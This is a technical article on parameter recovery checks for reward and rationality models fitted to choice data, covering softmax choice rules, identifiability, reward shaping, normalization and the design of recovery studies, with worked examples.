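# Parameter Recovery Checks for Reward Models Fitted to Behavior

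## Fitting a reward model to choices, then refitting it to simulated choices

Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers often try to infer what people value from what they choose. They build a mathematical model of how a person chooses, then find the values of its parameters, the numbers left open in the model, that make the observed choices most probable. These values serve as measurements of, for instance, how much a person dislikes losing money or how reliably they choose the better of two options. A *parameter recovery* check tests this procedure. The researcher picks parameter values, simulates choices from the model with those values, fits the model to the simulated choices in the usual way, and checks whether the fitted values match the original ones.

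Much can depend on such measurements. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from sequences of decisions. In one example, economists inferred Danish consumers' preferences about cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed how people would fare under other tax rates. In another, researchers estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The Google Maps study used *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from behavior in tasks where actions have later consequences.

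### The two parts of the model

Models of this kind combine a reward part with a rationality part. The *reward model* is a function, with parameters to be estimated, that assigns a value to each outcome, state or action. Walasek and Stewart's *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task* uses a reward model in which gains count at face value and losses are multiplied by λ, the person's loss aversion. A coin toss that pays $20 on heads and costs $10 on tails then has a value proportional to 20 − 10λ, so a person with λ = 2 is indifferent to it and a person with λ = 3 does better to refuse.

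Real choosers are less tidy than that. The same person may accept the toss on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday, and a model that forbids this would fail on almost any dataset. So the model needs a second part, a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one is the *softmax rule*:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′))

Here V(a) is the value of option a, and the sum runs over all the options on offer. The number β is the *rationality parameter*, which many papers call the inverse temperature. At β = 0 every option is equally likely whatever its value, and at a large β the best option wins nearly every time. With two options only the difference in value matters. If the better option is ahead by d, the rule reduces to

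P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

When d = 1, a person with β = 1 takes the better option 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time. IRL researchers often call the same assumption Boltzmann rationality.

Economists derive this formula differently. In McFadden's 1973 model, each option's value is the sum of a part the researcher can describe and a momentary influence only the chooser knows about, and the chooser always takes the option with the highest total. If the hidden influences follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, the choice probabilities take the softmax form, and β equals one divided by the scale of the hidden part. Rawat and Rust show that the formula also applies to sequential decisions, where an action's value includes the rewards it is expected to bring later. Although β is called the "rationality parameter", a low value can therefore describe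 either a careless person or a careful one whose reasons the researcher cannot see.

In many psychological experiments, people also have to learn the values as they go. The running example in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a player choosing between two slot machines, one that pays out on 20% of plays and one that pays out on 80%. In the simplest learning model, both machines start with a value of zero. After each play, the value of the chosen machine moves a fraction α of the way toward the payout. That fraction, the *learning rate*, has to be estimated along with β.

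### Twenty choices

In a smaller example, a person chooses 20 times between two options whose values differ by 1, and takes the better one 16 times. The values are known, so only β has to be estimated.

The probability p of taking the better option depends on β through the formula above. The *likelihood* of a given β is the probability that the model assigns to the observed choices at that β, which here is p¹⁶ × (1 − p)⁴. *Maximum-likelihood estimation* means choosing the β with the highest likelihood. In practice researchers maximize the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks at the same β, because a product of many numbers below 1 can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero. For these 20 choices the log-likelihood is −13.86 at β = 0, −10.01 at β = 1.39 and −12.97 at β = 3. Its slope is 16 − 20p, which is zero when p = 0.8, so the best β is the one at which the predicted share of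 better choices equals the observed share. Solving for β gives ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

Most models have no formula that gives the best-fitting parameters directly, so the researcher uses an optimization program. The program starts from a guess and adjusts the parameters until it can't find a nearby change that increases the log-likelihood. It may stop at a local maximum rather than the highest one, so the reported estimates depend on the software as well as the data. Wilson and Collins advise running the program from many random starting points and keeping the best result.

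It is harder to tell whether 1.39 is right for this person. An engineer can test a scale with a known weight, but there is no equivalent test here because nobody can observe a person's true reward function or true β. Lee, Criss and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Modeling in Cognitive Science*, describe the parameters of psychological models as standing for unobservable constructs. Galvan (2023), in *Recovering Free Parameters*, likewise notes that researchers cannot see participants' parameter values when they arrive at the laboratory. Asking participants helps only so far, since their answers are also behavior that must be interpreted.

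The researcher can get around this by simulating a person whose β they choose. If they set β to 1.39, then p = 0.8. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, records a better choice if the number is below 0.8 and a worse one otherwise, and repeats this until there are 20 choices. It then generates a second and third dataset the same way. The three datasets might contain 14, 16 and 18 better choices, which are ordinary results because the count has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 1.8. The same formula then gives an estimate of β for each dataset.

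| Dataset | Better choices | Worse choices | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 16 | 4 | ln(16/4) = 1.39 |
| Simulation 1 | 14 | 6 | ln(14/6) = 0.85 |
| Simulation 2 | 16 | 4 | ln(16/4) = 1.39 |
| Simulation 3 | 18 | 2 | ln(18/2) = 2.20 |

The three simulated choosers are identical, but their estimates range from 0.85 to 2.20. With 20 choices, a gap of that size can be pure chance. A psychologist who got these estimates from three real people might well conclude that one was more than twice as consistent as another, even if all three were equally consistent.

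### The recipe

The *generating value* is the value used to simulate a dataset, here 1.39, and the *recovered value* is the estimate from refitting. Wilson and Collins's version of the check has three steps.

1. Simulate. Choose generating values for all the parameters and have the model produce choices in the experiment as planned, with the same options and the same number of trials.
2. Refit. Fit the same model to the simulated choices, as though the generating values were unknown.
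3. Compare. Set the recovered values against the generating values, over many simulated datasets.

Ideally, the recovered parameter values correlate tightly with the simulated ones and are neither too high nor too low on average. When they don't, Wilson and Collins suspect either a bug in the code, which they call fairly likely from their own experience, or an experiment that yields too little information about the model. Researchers can easily find either problem before recruiting participants. Galvan describes the logic as a deduction followed by an inference. The researcher simulates choices from known parameters, then fits the model to those choices to see whether it recovers the original parameters.

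### What can go wrong with an estimate

Some failures would remain even with unlimited data. A parameter is *identifiable* when different values of it imply different behavior, so that enough data could tell them apart. In the example, β is identifiable only because the value difference was fixed at 1. If the researcher also had to estimate that difference, a β of 1.39 with a difference of 1 would predict the same choices as a β of 0.69 with a difference of 2, and no number of trials could separate them. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, describe a case from Humphries and colleagues (2015), who fitted a popular learning model to choices in a gambling task. One set of best-fitting values described a participant as having a good memory and making impulsive, consistent choices. Another set fitted equally well but described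 the same participant as forgetful, inconsistent and more concerned with losses than with wins.

An identifiable parameter can still be hard to estimate from the available data. *Estimator bias* is the average difference between the estimate and the true value over repeated datasets, and imprecision is the scatter of the estimates around their own average. The estimates in the table are clearly scattered, and they also show some bias. Two fewer choices of the better option than expected lower the estimate by 0.54, while two more raise it by 0.81, so the errors do not cancel. Models with several parameters can also have what Spektor and Kellen call sloppiness, where a change in one parameter partly makes up for a change in another, so that quite different combinations fit a realistic dataset almost equally well. More trials or a better choice of options may reduce this problem, but they would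 not help with a parameter that is not identifiable at all.

A model is *misspecified* when no parameter values make it match the process that produced the behavior. The person may have followed a habit, misunderstood the options, or stopped paying attention halfway through. The formula returns 1.39 for any 16 better choices out of 20, however they came about. A recovery check cannot detect misspecification, because the simulated choices come from the model itself. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, written for researchers who combine brain recordings with choice data, recommends refitting simulated data before trusting any new model, but only to establish that results are self-consistent, "whether or not the model is reflective of reality".

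### Model recovery and comparison with real behavior

Researchers also use simulation to check *model recovery*, which is how often a comparison between models picks the one that generated the data. They simulate data from each candidate model, fit every candidate to every dataset, and count the correct picks. Wilson and Collins did this with five models of the slot-machine task. When the simulated choices were noisy, the comparison picked the most complex model for only 30% of the datasets that model had generated. A researcher can therefore recover a model's parameters well and still be unable to tell that model from a rival. Model recovery also covers only the candidates tested, even when every pick is correct.

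Of these checks, only comparing simulated with real behavior can use a person's actual choices as evidence against the model. The researcher fits the model to real choices, simulates choices from the fitted values, and checks whether they show the same patterns as the real ones. Statisticians call the Bayesian version a *posterior predictive check*. The comparison must use a pattern that the fit did not already guarantee. In the 20-choice example, the simulations will average 16 better choices however the person was actually choosing, because the estimate was set to match that number. Comparing whether the four worse choices were scattered or all came at the end would be more informative, because the model predicts no particular order.

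Some papers now report the full set of checks. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* uses 200 simulated experiments to test whether its model comparison picks the right model. It also correlates simulated with recovered values of the learning rate, β and a third parameter, and separately compares simulations from the fitted model with the observed choices.

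### From risky choice to routine use

When Wilson and Collins introduce the check, they cite a study of gambling decisions, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*. Cumulative prospect theory is an influential account of risky choice, with one parameter for loss aversion and others for curvature, which is how quickly the value of extra money tails off. Nilsson and colleagues used a recovery study to illustrate a new estimation method, and it exposed a fault in the model. Loss aversion and the curvature for losses affect predicted choices so similarly that a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Spektor and Kellen report that Nilsson and colleagues dealt with this by forcing the curvature to be the same for losses as for gains. In the same year, Ahn, Krawitz and colleagues ran a simulation study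 of the same family of estimation methods, in a task where people learn from wins and losses. By 2019 the check had become general advice. Wilson and Collins called it a crucial part of any model-based analysis, while Lee and colleagues were asking what psychology's wider reform movement, prompted partly by failed replications, should mean for modelers. Today *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* includes a recovery study among the things readers should look for in a modeling paper, and many papers give it a short section of its own. The one in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* uses 200 simulated agents, and *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* covers three slot-machine tasks, one of them with notably worse recovery than the others. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward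 processing parameters* grades the correlations from poor (below 0.4) to excellent (above 0.75), and rates a reward-sensitivity parameter with a correlation of 0.459 as "fair". Researchers also use recovery to compare fitting methods. Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025), in *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, compared several methods this way. For models without a group level, they recommend loss functions that keep a few stray choices from distorting the fit.

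## What choices can and cannot reveal about rewards and rationality

A recovery check can succeed only for parameters that affect choices. Researchers have worked out exactly which changes to a softmax chooser's rewards leave its behavior unchanged, so it is often possible to determine mathematically whether a parameter affects choices before running a simulation.

### Changes that leave no trace

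Suppose the values of all the options on offer rise by the same number k. The softmax rule then gives option a the probability

exp(β × (V(a) + k)) / Σ exp(β × (V(a′) + k))

Adding a constant k to every reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(β × k), so the factor cancels. A person with β = 1 who values two options at 3 and 2 picks the better one 73% of the time, and so does a person who values them at 103 and 102. Someone's choices between two meals therefore may not reveal whether they like both or dislike both.

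Choices also cannot reveal a change in the scale of the values if β offsets it. The rule contains only the product β × V(a), so multiplying every value by a positive number c and dividing β by c leaves its predictions unchanged. This is why the 20 choices in the earlier example could not separate β from the value difference. For the same reason, choices may not distinguish a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares little but chooses carefully.

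Tasks with several steps allow a subtler change. For example, a commuter with β = 1 either walks to work or goes to the station and chooses there between the train and the bus. Here are two sets of rewards for this commuter.

| Choice | Rider's reward | Trainspotter's reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home: walk | 2 | 2 | 42% |
| At home: go to the station | 0 | 3 | 58% |
| At the station: train | 2 | −1 | 73% |
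| At the station: bus | 1 | −2 | 27% |

The rider likes traveling by train and is indifferent to the station. The trainspotter loves the station and dislikes both vehicles. At the station, each prefers the train to the bus by 1, so each takes the train 73% of the time. For the rider, being at the station is worth ln(e² + e¹) = 2.31, slightly more than the train alone, because the bus will appeal more on some days. Getting there adds 0, so going to the station is worth 2.31, compared with 2 for walking. For the trainspotter, being at the station is worth ln(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = −0.69, but getting there adds 3, so the total is also 2.31.

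This change is an instance of *potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and replaces the reward r(s, a) for action a with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 3 at the station and 0 everywhere else. Shaping adds an amount when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so over a whole course of action only the Φ of the starting state remains. Shaping therefore changes Q(s, a), the value of an action with later rewards included, to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels in the softmax rule. Adding 3 to the train and the bus alone could change choices at home, because it would make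 the station more attractive from there.

### How much remains open

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, once β and γ are fixed and the commuter's beliefs about where each action leads are known, two rewards produce the same softmax behavior if and only if they differ by shaping. All the rewards that imply the same behavior form an *equivalence class*, with one free number for each state. For example, a task with 100 states and 4 actions in each has 400 rewards, but only 300 independent choice probabilities to estimate them from.

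If rewards can also depend on where an action leads, the class of indistinguishable rewards grows. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that moving reward between an action's possible outcomes does not change the predicted behavior as long as the average stays the same. An action that brings 10 half the time and nothing otherwise is indistinguishable from one that always brings 5. They prove this for two versions of the sequential softmax model, one in which people value actions as if all their later choices will be perfect and one in which they allow for randomness in those choices.

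The rewards in the class still have a good deal in common. In the table, both sets of rewards give the whole trip by train a value of 2, the trip by bus 1 and the walk 2. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that behavior always determines the difference in value between two *policies* (rules for what to do in each state), provided the environment and the discount factor stay the same. It also determines what the person would do if an option disappeared. For example, if the train stops running and the commuter knows it, both sets of rewards imply a 27% chance of going to the station.

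Changing where actions lead can reveal differences between rewards that previously produced the same behavior. Suppose the station is locked and the trip ends at the gate. The rider now compares 0 with 2 and goes 12% of the time, while the trainspotter compares 3 with 2 and goes 73% of the time. Rawat and Rust warn economists that rewards that are equivalent under one set of transition probabilities imply different behavior under another. Skalse and Abate prove that, however slightly the new environment differs from the old one, some rewards that the old behavior could not separate are as far apart in the new one as their measure of distance allows. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, so a researcher who can rule out the less plausible ones may do much better.

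Observing someone in a second environment can help identify their reward. A researcher who saw the commuter's visits fall to 12% when the station was locked could reject the trainspotter's reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the rewards up to a constant.

So far the commuter's beliefs and discount factor have been known, which they rarely are. Rawat and Rust count what a researcher would have to estimate otherwise. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the unknowns number

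1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

With 10 states and 3 actions, the model has 321 unknowns: the discount factor, 20 rewards (with one per state already left out), and 300 values for beliefs about where each action leads. Behavior supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, which is 20 here. Economists usually fix the discount factor and assume that people's beliefs match the real transition probabilities, so only the rewards are left to estimate. Sometimes they can assume the rewards and estimate the beliefs instead. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, winning a game plausibly counts as 1 and losing it as 0, so the researchers could use serves to estimate what players believe about their chances.

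### Rewards and planning

All of this assumes the softmax rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behavior reveals without any such rule. They call whatever turns a person's rewards into behavior a *planner*, and they show that any reward function fits any behavior under some planner. They prove this simply by choosing the planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the rewards are.

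They also construct three explanations that fit any deterministic policy perfectly. The person may have no preferences and act from fixed habit. The person may get a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always take the largest immediate reward. Or the person may want the opposite of everything they do and reliably pick the worst option by their own preferences. Watching the person in more environments can resolve the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, but it need not rule out any of these explanations.

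Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations would not rule these out, even if they seem contrived, because they are about as simple as explanations get. A short program can build each of them from the policy, whereas a realistic account of human biases takes a long one. This argument is less rigorous than the one-line proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and they have to restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who hopes that simplicity alone will pick out the right rewards. They conclude that researchers need assumptions about rewards or planning that observation cannot supply.

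The softmax rule with a positive β is one such assumption. If a researcher lets β go negative, multiplying β and all the rewards by −1 leaves every probability the same, so the choices are again consistent with a person who wants the opposite of what they do. A recovery check also takes the planner as given.

Even a modest departure from the standard planner can make behavior less informative about rewards. Most IRL models give a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. Psychologists often find that a hyperbolic weight such as 1/(1 + t) fits people better, and people who discount this way can change their minds partway through a plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of buying a gym membership, with a reward of −1, then exercising one step later, with a reward of −16, and receiving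 a benefit of 30 one step after that. At home the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate show that when people discount in any way other than γᵗ, their behavior generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the best policy for them.

### What ambiguity looks like in a recovery plot

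A graph of the log-likelihood makes these ambiguities visible as a ridge, a line of parameter values along which the height does not change. Take the 20 choices again, and suppose the researcher estimates both β and the value difference d. Every pair with β × d = 1.39 reaches the maximum log-likelihood of −10.01. Where the fitting program stops on this ridge depends on where it started. A program that always climbs in tiny steps in the steepest direction would give these results:

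| Starting β | Starting d | Estimated β | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.03 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.46 | 3.03 |

With random starting points, a plot of recovered against generating β would show wide scatter, while the same plot for the product β × d would lie close to the diagonal. The errors would also be correlated. Whenever the estimate of β was double its true value, the estimate of d would be half its true value. Shaping also produces correlated errors. If the estimated reward for going to the station is 3 too high, the estimates for the train and the bus are both 3 too low. Plotting each parameter separately will miss these patterns, but plotting the errors in one parameter against the errors in another makes them clear.

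A fixed starting point can hide the ridge. Suppose a researcher simulates people with β between 0.5 and 4, always with d = 1, and starts every fit from β = 1 and d = 1. With plenty of data, the program returns the square root of each generating β. The recovered values run from 0.71 to 2. They are in the right order, and their correlation with the generating values is close to 1, even though the choices contain no information about β on its own.

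### Restoring identifiability by convention

Researchers usually handle exact ambiguities with *normalization*, a rule that keeps only one member of each equivalence class. For scale, the simplest rule is to set β to 1, as van der Laan and colleagues do, and measure rewards in the resulting units. If the softmax model is otherwise right, fixing β at the wrong value does not change the ranking of policies.

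Another rule fixes the size of the rewards and leaves β free. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use choices between pairs of texts to infer how much a user cares about different qualities of a text. Their model scores each text on every quality, multiplies the scores by the user's weights, and divides the total by a temperature, which is 1/β. Without a further rule, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 with a temperature of 0.5 would be equivalent to weights of 1.2 and 0.8 with a temperature of 1. Shen and colleagues require the weights to sum to one, which excludes the second set of weights. The weights then describe only relative importance, so a user who cares twice as much about everything gets the same weights and twice the β.

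Normalizing the weights cannot make up for uninformative comparisons. If one text in every pair beats the other by the same margin on both of two qualities, any weights that sum to one give the same total advantage. Even 10,000 choices would then reveal something about the temperature but nothing about the weights. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that choices carry no direct information about combinations of weights that the differences between the texts don't test.

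Removing the ambiguity that shaping creates takes one rule per state. A common rule sets the reward of one anchor action in each state to a known value, usually zero. With walking and the bus as anchors, both the rider's and the trainspotter's rewards become 0 for walking, −1 for going to the station, 1 for the train and 0 for the bus. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general rule that fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero is a special case.

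Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", and the commuter example illustrates the problem. The anchored rewards fit the original behavior perfectly, but they imply a 27% chance that the rider goes to the locked station, when the rider would go 12% of the time. An anchor is easier to justify when its reward is known. Rawat and Rust give the example of readers of serialized fiction, who can always quit, and for whom quitting plausibly brings no further reward or cost.

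### The trap of simulating from a fitted reward

Many researchers choose generating values close to the estimates from their real participants, so that the check covers the kind of people the study is about. This can make recovery look excellent even when the estimates are wrong. When a whole class of rewards fits the choices equally well, the estimation method returns one member of that class, determined by its starting point, its prior or a penalty on large values. Applied to choices simulated from that member, the same method will return it again, although the person's actual rewards may be a different member of the class.

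The clearest case is an estimator that skips the estimation. It sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

The reward log π(a | s), where π is the observed policy, always reproduces π when β is 1. If all states have a value of zero, the future adds nothing to any action, so Q(s, a) is log π(a | s) and exp(Q(s, a)) is π(a | s). The value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of these terms over all actions. The probabilities sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state does have a value of zero. The softmax rule therefore gives each action its original probability, π(a | s). The argument requires only that every action have some chance of occurring, so it holds whatever the reason for the person's behavior.

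If the softmax model is right, the log-policy reward belongs to the same class as the person's true reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it equals the true reward after shaping, with Φ(s) equal to the value of state s. They use it to compare policies, since every reward in the class gives the same comparisons. Rawat and Rust, who are interested in the rewards themselves, call the log-policy reward a "trivial estimator".

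Suppose a researcher runs a recovery check with this estimator, using unlimited simulated data from each of three generating reward functions. All three produce the same choice probabilities, so the estimator recovers the same rewards each time: −0.86 for walking, −0.55 for the station, −0.31 for the train and −1.31 for the bus.

| Generating reward | Walk | Station | Train | Bus | Correlation with recovered rewards |
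|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 1.00 |
| Rider | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Trainspotter | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0.35 |

A researcher who fits a model to the commuter's real choices and then simulates from it sees only the top row. If the commuter is actually the rider, the estimates that passed the check are nearly unrelated to the true values. The estimates also imply that the commuter would go to a locked station 58% of the time, as often as before.

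Less trivial estimators have the same problem. One with a very small penalty on the squares of the rewards would return 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.6 for the four choices, because these rewards have the smallest sum of squares in the class. It would return the same four numbers after simulation and refitting.

The remedy is to generate data from other members of the class as well, either by drawing a random Φ for each state and applying the shaping formula, or by multiplying the rewards by some c and dividing β by c. Comparing the raw rewards then shows how much two equally good explanations can differ. Comparing the normalized rewards tests whether the software recovers what the choices do determine. With walking and the bus as anchors, all three rows of the table become 0, −1, 1 and 0, and recovery is perfect. A paper can fairly report this result if it draws conclusions only from the normalized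 rewards, but the result doesn't justify saying that this commuter likes trains.

### Unlimited data and realistic data

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, shows how much identifiability and precision can differ. The study models how language models choose between uncertain options. An option's value is its expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by the chooser's beliefs about how likely they are. The study's parameters are the utilities of the outcomes, the weights that turn an option's features into those beliefs, and β, which Helzner calls sensitivity.

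Helzner fixes the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, because rescaling the utilities is equivalent to rescaling β. The log odds of choosing one option over another are β times the difference in their expected utilities. If the expected utilities are known, one set of options with unequal values is enough to identify β. In practice they are not known, and the proof alone does not guarantee that β can be recovered together with beliefs and utilities, so Helzner checked this by simulation. The 90% interval for β contained the value used to generate the data in 45 of 50 simulated datasets, which is the expected rate, but the estimates for the largest values were too low.

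Recovery was worse for beliefs and utilities. An option can look good because the chooser expects a good outcome or because they value a middling one highly, so errors in the estimated beliefs can offset errors in the estimated utilities. The intervals for both were wide, and their errors were correlated. The poor recovery was due to too little data, since the beliefs are identifiable in this design, at least locally. They have 10 free weights, and the 15 options supply up to 14 independent differences in expected utility. Helzner confirmed numerically, at 20 sets of weights drawn from the prior, that these differences respond to changes in all 10.

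A second simulation study, with 100 rounds, measured the effect of more data. Doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in β by 27%, close to the 29% expected if errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Helzner then replaced half of the 50 choices with gambles whose probabilities were stated. In theory this makes the utilities identifiable, because beliefs no longer affect those choices, but the intervals for the utilities narrowed by only 0.8%.

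The beliefs have a different problem in Helzner's application to real choices by the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where there are too few options to identify them. The models chose among 30 insurance claims or 30 gambles, each described by 32 features. This gives 64 free belief weights for the claims and 96 for the gambles, but 30 options provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. More choices among the same options would not identify the weights, so Helzner compares the language models only on β.

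## How to design a recovery study and read its results

Helzner's simulations show that even when choices identify a parameter in principle, its estimates can be far off in practice. A recovery study measures this error, but the result also depends on the study's design. With the same task, model and software, changing only the generating values can move the correlation between generating and recovered values from 0.58 to 0.90.

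### Four sources of generating values

Many researchers simulate choices using the parameter values they fitted to their participants. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, Seon and Chung (2025) studied how people gamble when they believe that a cautious or a daring partner will see their choices. They fitted their model to 43 participants, simulated choices from each participant's estimates, and refitted the model to those choices.

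A grid covers the possibilities more evenly. Pauli, Brazil and colleagues (2023), in *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence*, modeled how 742 young people learn from reward and punishment. For each of the model's four parameters, they took ten evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest estimates and added a little noise. This gave 10,000 combinations, and they simulated 10,000 participants. Some of these combinations are rare in real people, but a grid is good for finding where recovery fails. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) used a grid and found that above a learning rate of 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true learning rate and mostly reflected how noisy the simulated choices were.

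Each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations in a grid, so some researchers instead draw values at random from the same range. In *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments*, Vogel, Priestley and colleagues (2026) studied when people interrupt a film to earn rewards for themselves or for a stranger. They simulated 5,000 agents, drawing parameters uniformly between the lowest and highest values observed in real participants.

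Drawing from a prior can make some values more common than others. *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences* drew each parameter from a normal distribution that its fitting procedure had estimated for the whole population, so typical values came up often and extreme ones rarely. A researcher with no data yet has to choose the prior. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, uses a uniform prior over the whole range that the fitting program may search.

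Economists often simulate from a single set of parameter values. In *Estimation of Rational Inattention–Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), every parameter has a true value of 0.5, and the simulations vary only the sample size. Repeating the simulation with one set of values separates bias from random scatter in the estimates, but the result may not hold for other values. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* both varies the parameters and repeats the simulation, using 100 parameter combinations per model and 100 simulated datasets for each combination.

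The researcher has to decide how wide a range of parameter values to cover. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins recommend matching the range of the fits to real data, or the range in earlier studies if there are no fits yet. For a completely new model, they recommend as wide a range as possible. Recovery often fails at large β, where different values produce nearly the same behavior. If two options differ in value by 1, a person with β = 5 picks the better one 99.3% of the time and a person with β = 8 does so 99.97% of the time. Over 20 choices, neither is likely to make a mistake. This failure matters little if real participants have much lower values, but if they do reach β = 5, the check has to include values that high.

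Parameters may also be correlated across people, and researchers differ on whether to keep those correlations. *A systematic investigation* took each whole combination of parameter values from one participant's fit, which preserved the correlations. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration* shuffled each parameter's fitted values across participants, which kept the spread of every parameter but removed nearly all correlation between them. Shuffling produces some unlikely combinations, but any sizable correlation among the recovered values must then come from the fitting.

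### Matching the real analysis

Simulated data should contain as much information as the real data and no more, which most obviously means having the same number of trials. Errors shrink roughly with the square root of that number, so a simulation with four times as many trials as the experiment will make the typical error look about half its real size.

A very long simulation can still be useful as a first step. In *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, the first simulations have 8,000 trials per agent and the second have 250, which matches the experiment with the fewest trials. If recovery fails even with 8,000 trials, the likely cause is a bug or an unidentifiable parameter. If it fails only with 250, the experiment is too short.

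An average trial count can hide participants with very little data. *How sleeping minds decide*, which examines how people tell words from made-up words while asleep, keeps each participant's actual number of trials for every type of word and stage of sleep in its simulations. Healthy participants had only three to five trials per condition in light sleep, too few for the complex fit, so the recovery study covers only participants with narcolepsy and its results can't be extended to the healthy group.

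The options offered matter as much as the number of trials. If every coin toss in an experiment is so bad that almost anyone would refuse it, even hundreds of refusals will provide little information about loss aversion. *Competing cognitive pressures* therefore gave each artificial agent the sequence of stimuli that a real participant had seen. Where participants in *A systematic investigation* had faced different questions, each simulated person answered the questions given to the participant whose parameters it used. In learning tasks, the computer must also draw new payouts instead of replaying the recorded ones, because a simulated player may choose a slot machine that the real player passed over.

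The study should also use the same estimator, with the same priors, for real and simulated choices. Vogel and colleagues used one procedure for both. Matching the two takes more care with *hierarchical* methods, which estimate each person's parameter value together with its distribution across the group, and pull individual estimates toward the group mean. If the simulated people come from an evenly spaced grid, such a method will usually find a wider spread than in the real sample and pull individual estimates toward the mean less. The simulated group should therefore have the same size and spread as the real one.

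The starting points of the fitting search can make a recovery check too easy or too hard. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas*, ran their fitting program from 500 starting points for each participant. If they had used only one for the simulated data, the program might have got stuck at a poor fit that the real analysis would have avoided. Starting each search at the parameter value that generated the data is worse, because it gives the program the answer.

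### What each measure misses

The usual summary is Pearson's correlation, r, between generating and recovered values. It equals 1 whenever the points lie on any rising straight line, so r is still 1 if every recovered value is too high by exactly 1. That error doesn't affect a study that only ranks people by loss aversion, but it does distort individual estimates. A person whose true λ is 0.8, who gives losses less weight than gains, would get an estimate of 1.8 and look strongly loss-averse.

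A few extreme estimates can also change r a lot. In *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, a study of eyewitness identification, two of the three models produced a few outliers, most likely because the fitting program had stopped at a local optimum. Scatterplots showed nearly perfect recovery for the other estimates. Wilson and Collins strongly recommend such plots, which also show bias and whether the quality of recovery varies across the range.

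*Mean error*, the average of recovered minus generating values, measures the constant bias that r misses. It can be zero when large errors cancel, as when low values come out too high and high values too low. Outliers affect it even more than they affect r. In the example with 20 choices and a true β of 1.39, about 1.2% of simulated people never pick the worse option. Their best-fitting β is infinite, so the program reports the upper limit the researcher set. With a limit of 10 the mean error is 0.19, and with a limit of 100 it is 1.22, although the estimates for everyone else are identical. The median error is zero in both cases.

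*Root-mean-square error* (RMSE) combines bias and scatter. The researcher squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. Over repeated datasets from one generating value,

RMSE² = bias² + variance of the estimates

so RMSE alone can't show which of the two is to blame. For this reason, *Estimation of Rational Inattention–Additive Random Utility Models* reports all three. With 200 observations the biases are between 0.012 and 0.016, small beside the RMSEs, so most of the error is scatter. In *Posterior accuracy and calibration under misspecification in Bayesian generalized linear models* (2023), the same formula applies to draws from the posterior of a single fit. An RMSE of that kind includes the uncertainty around the estimate, so it can be large even when the posterior mean is exactly right.

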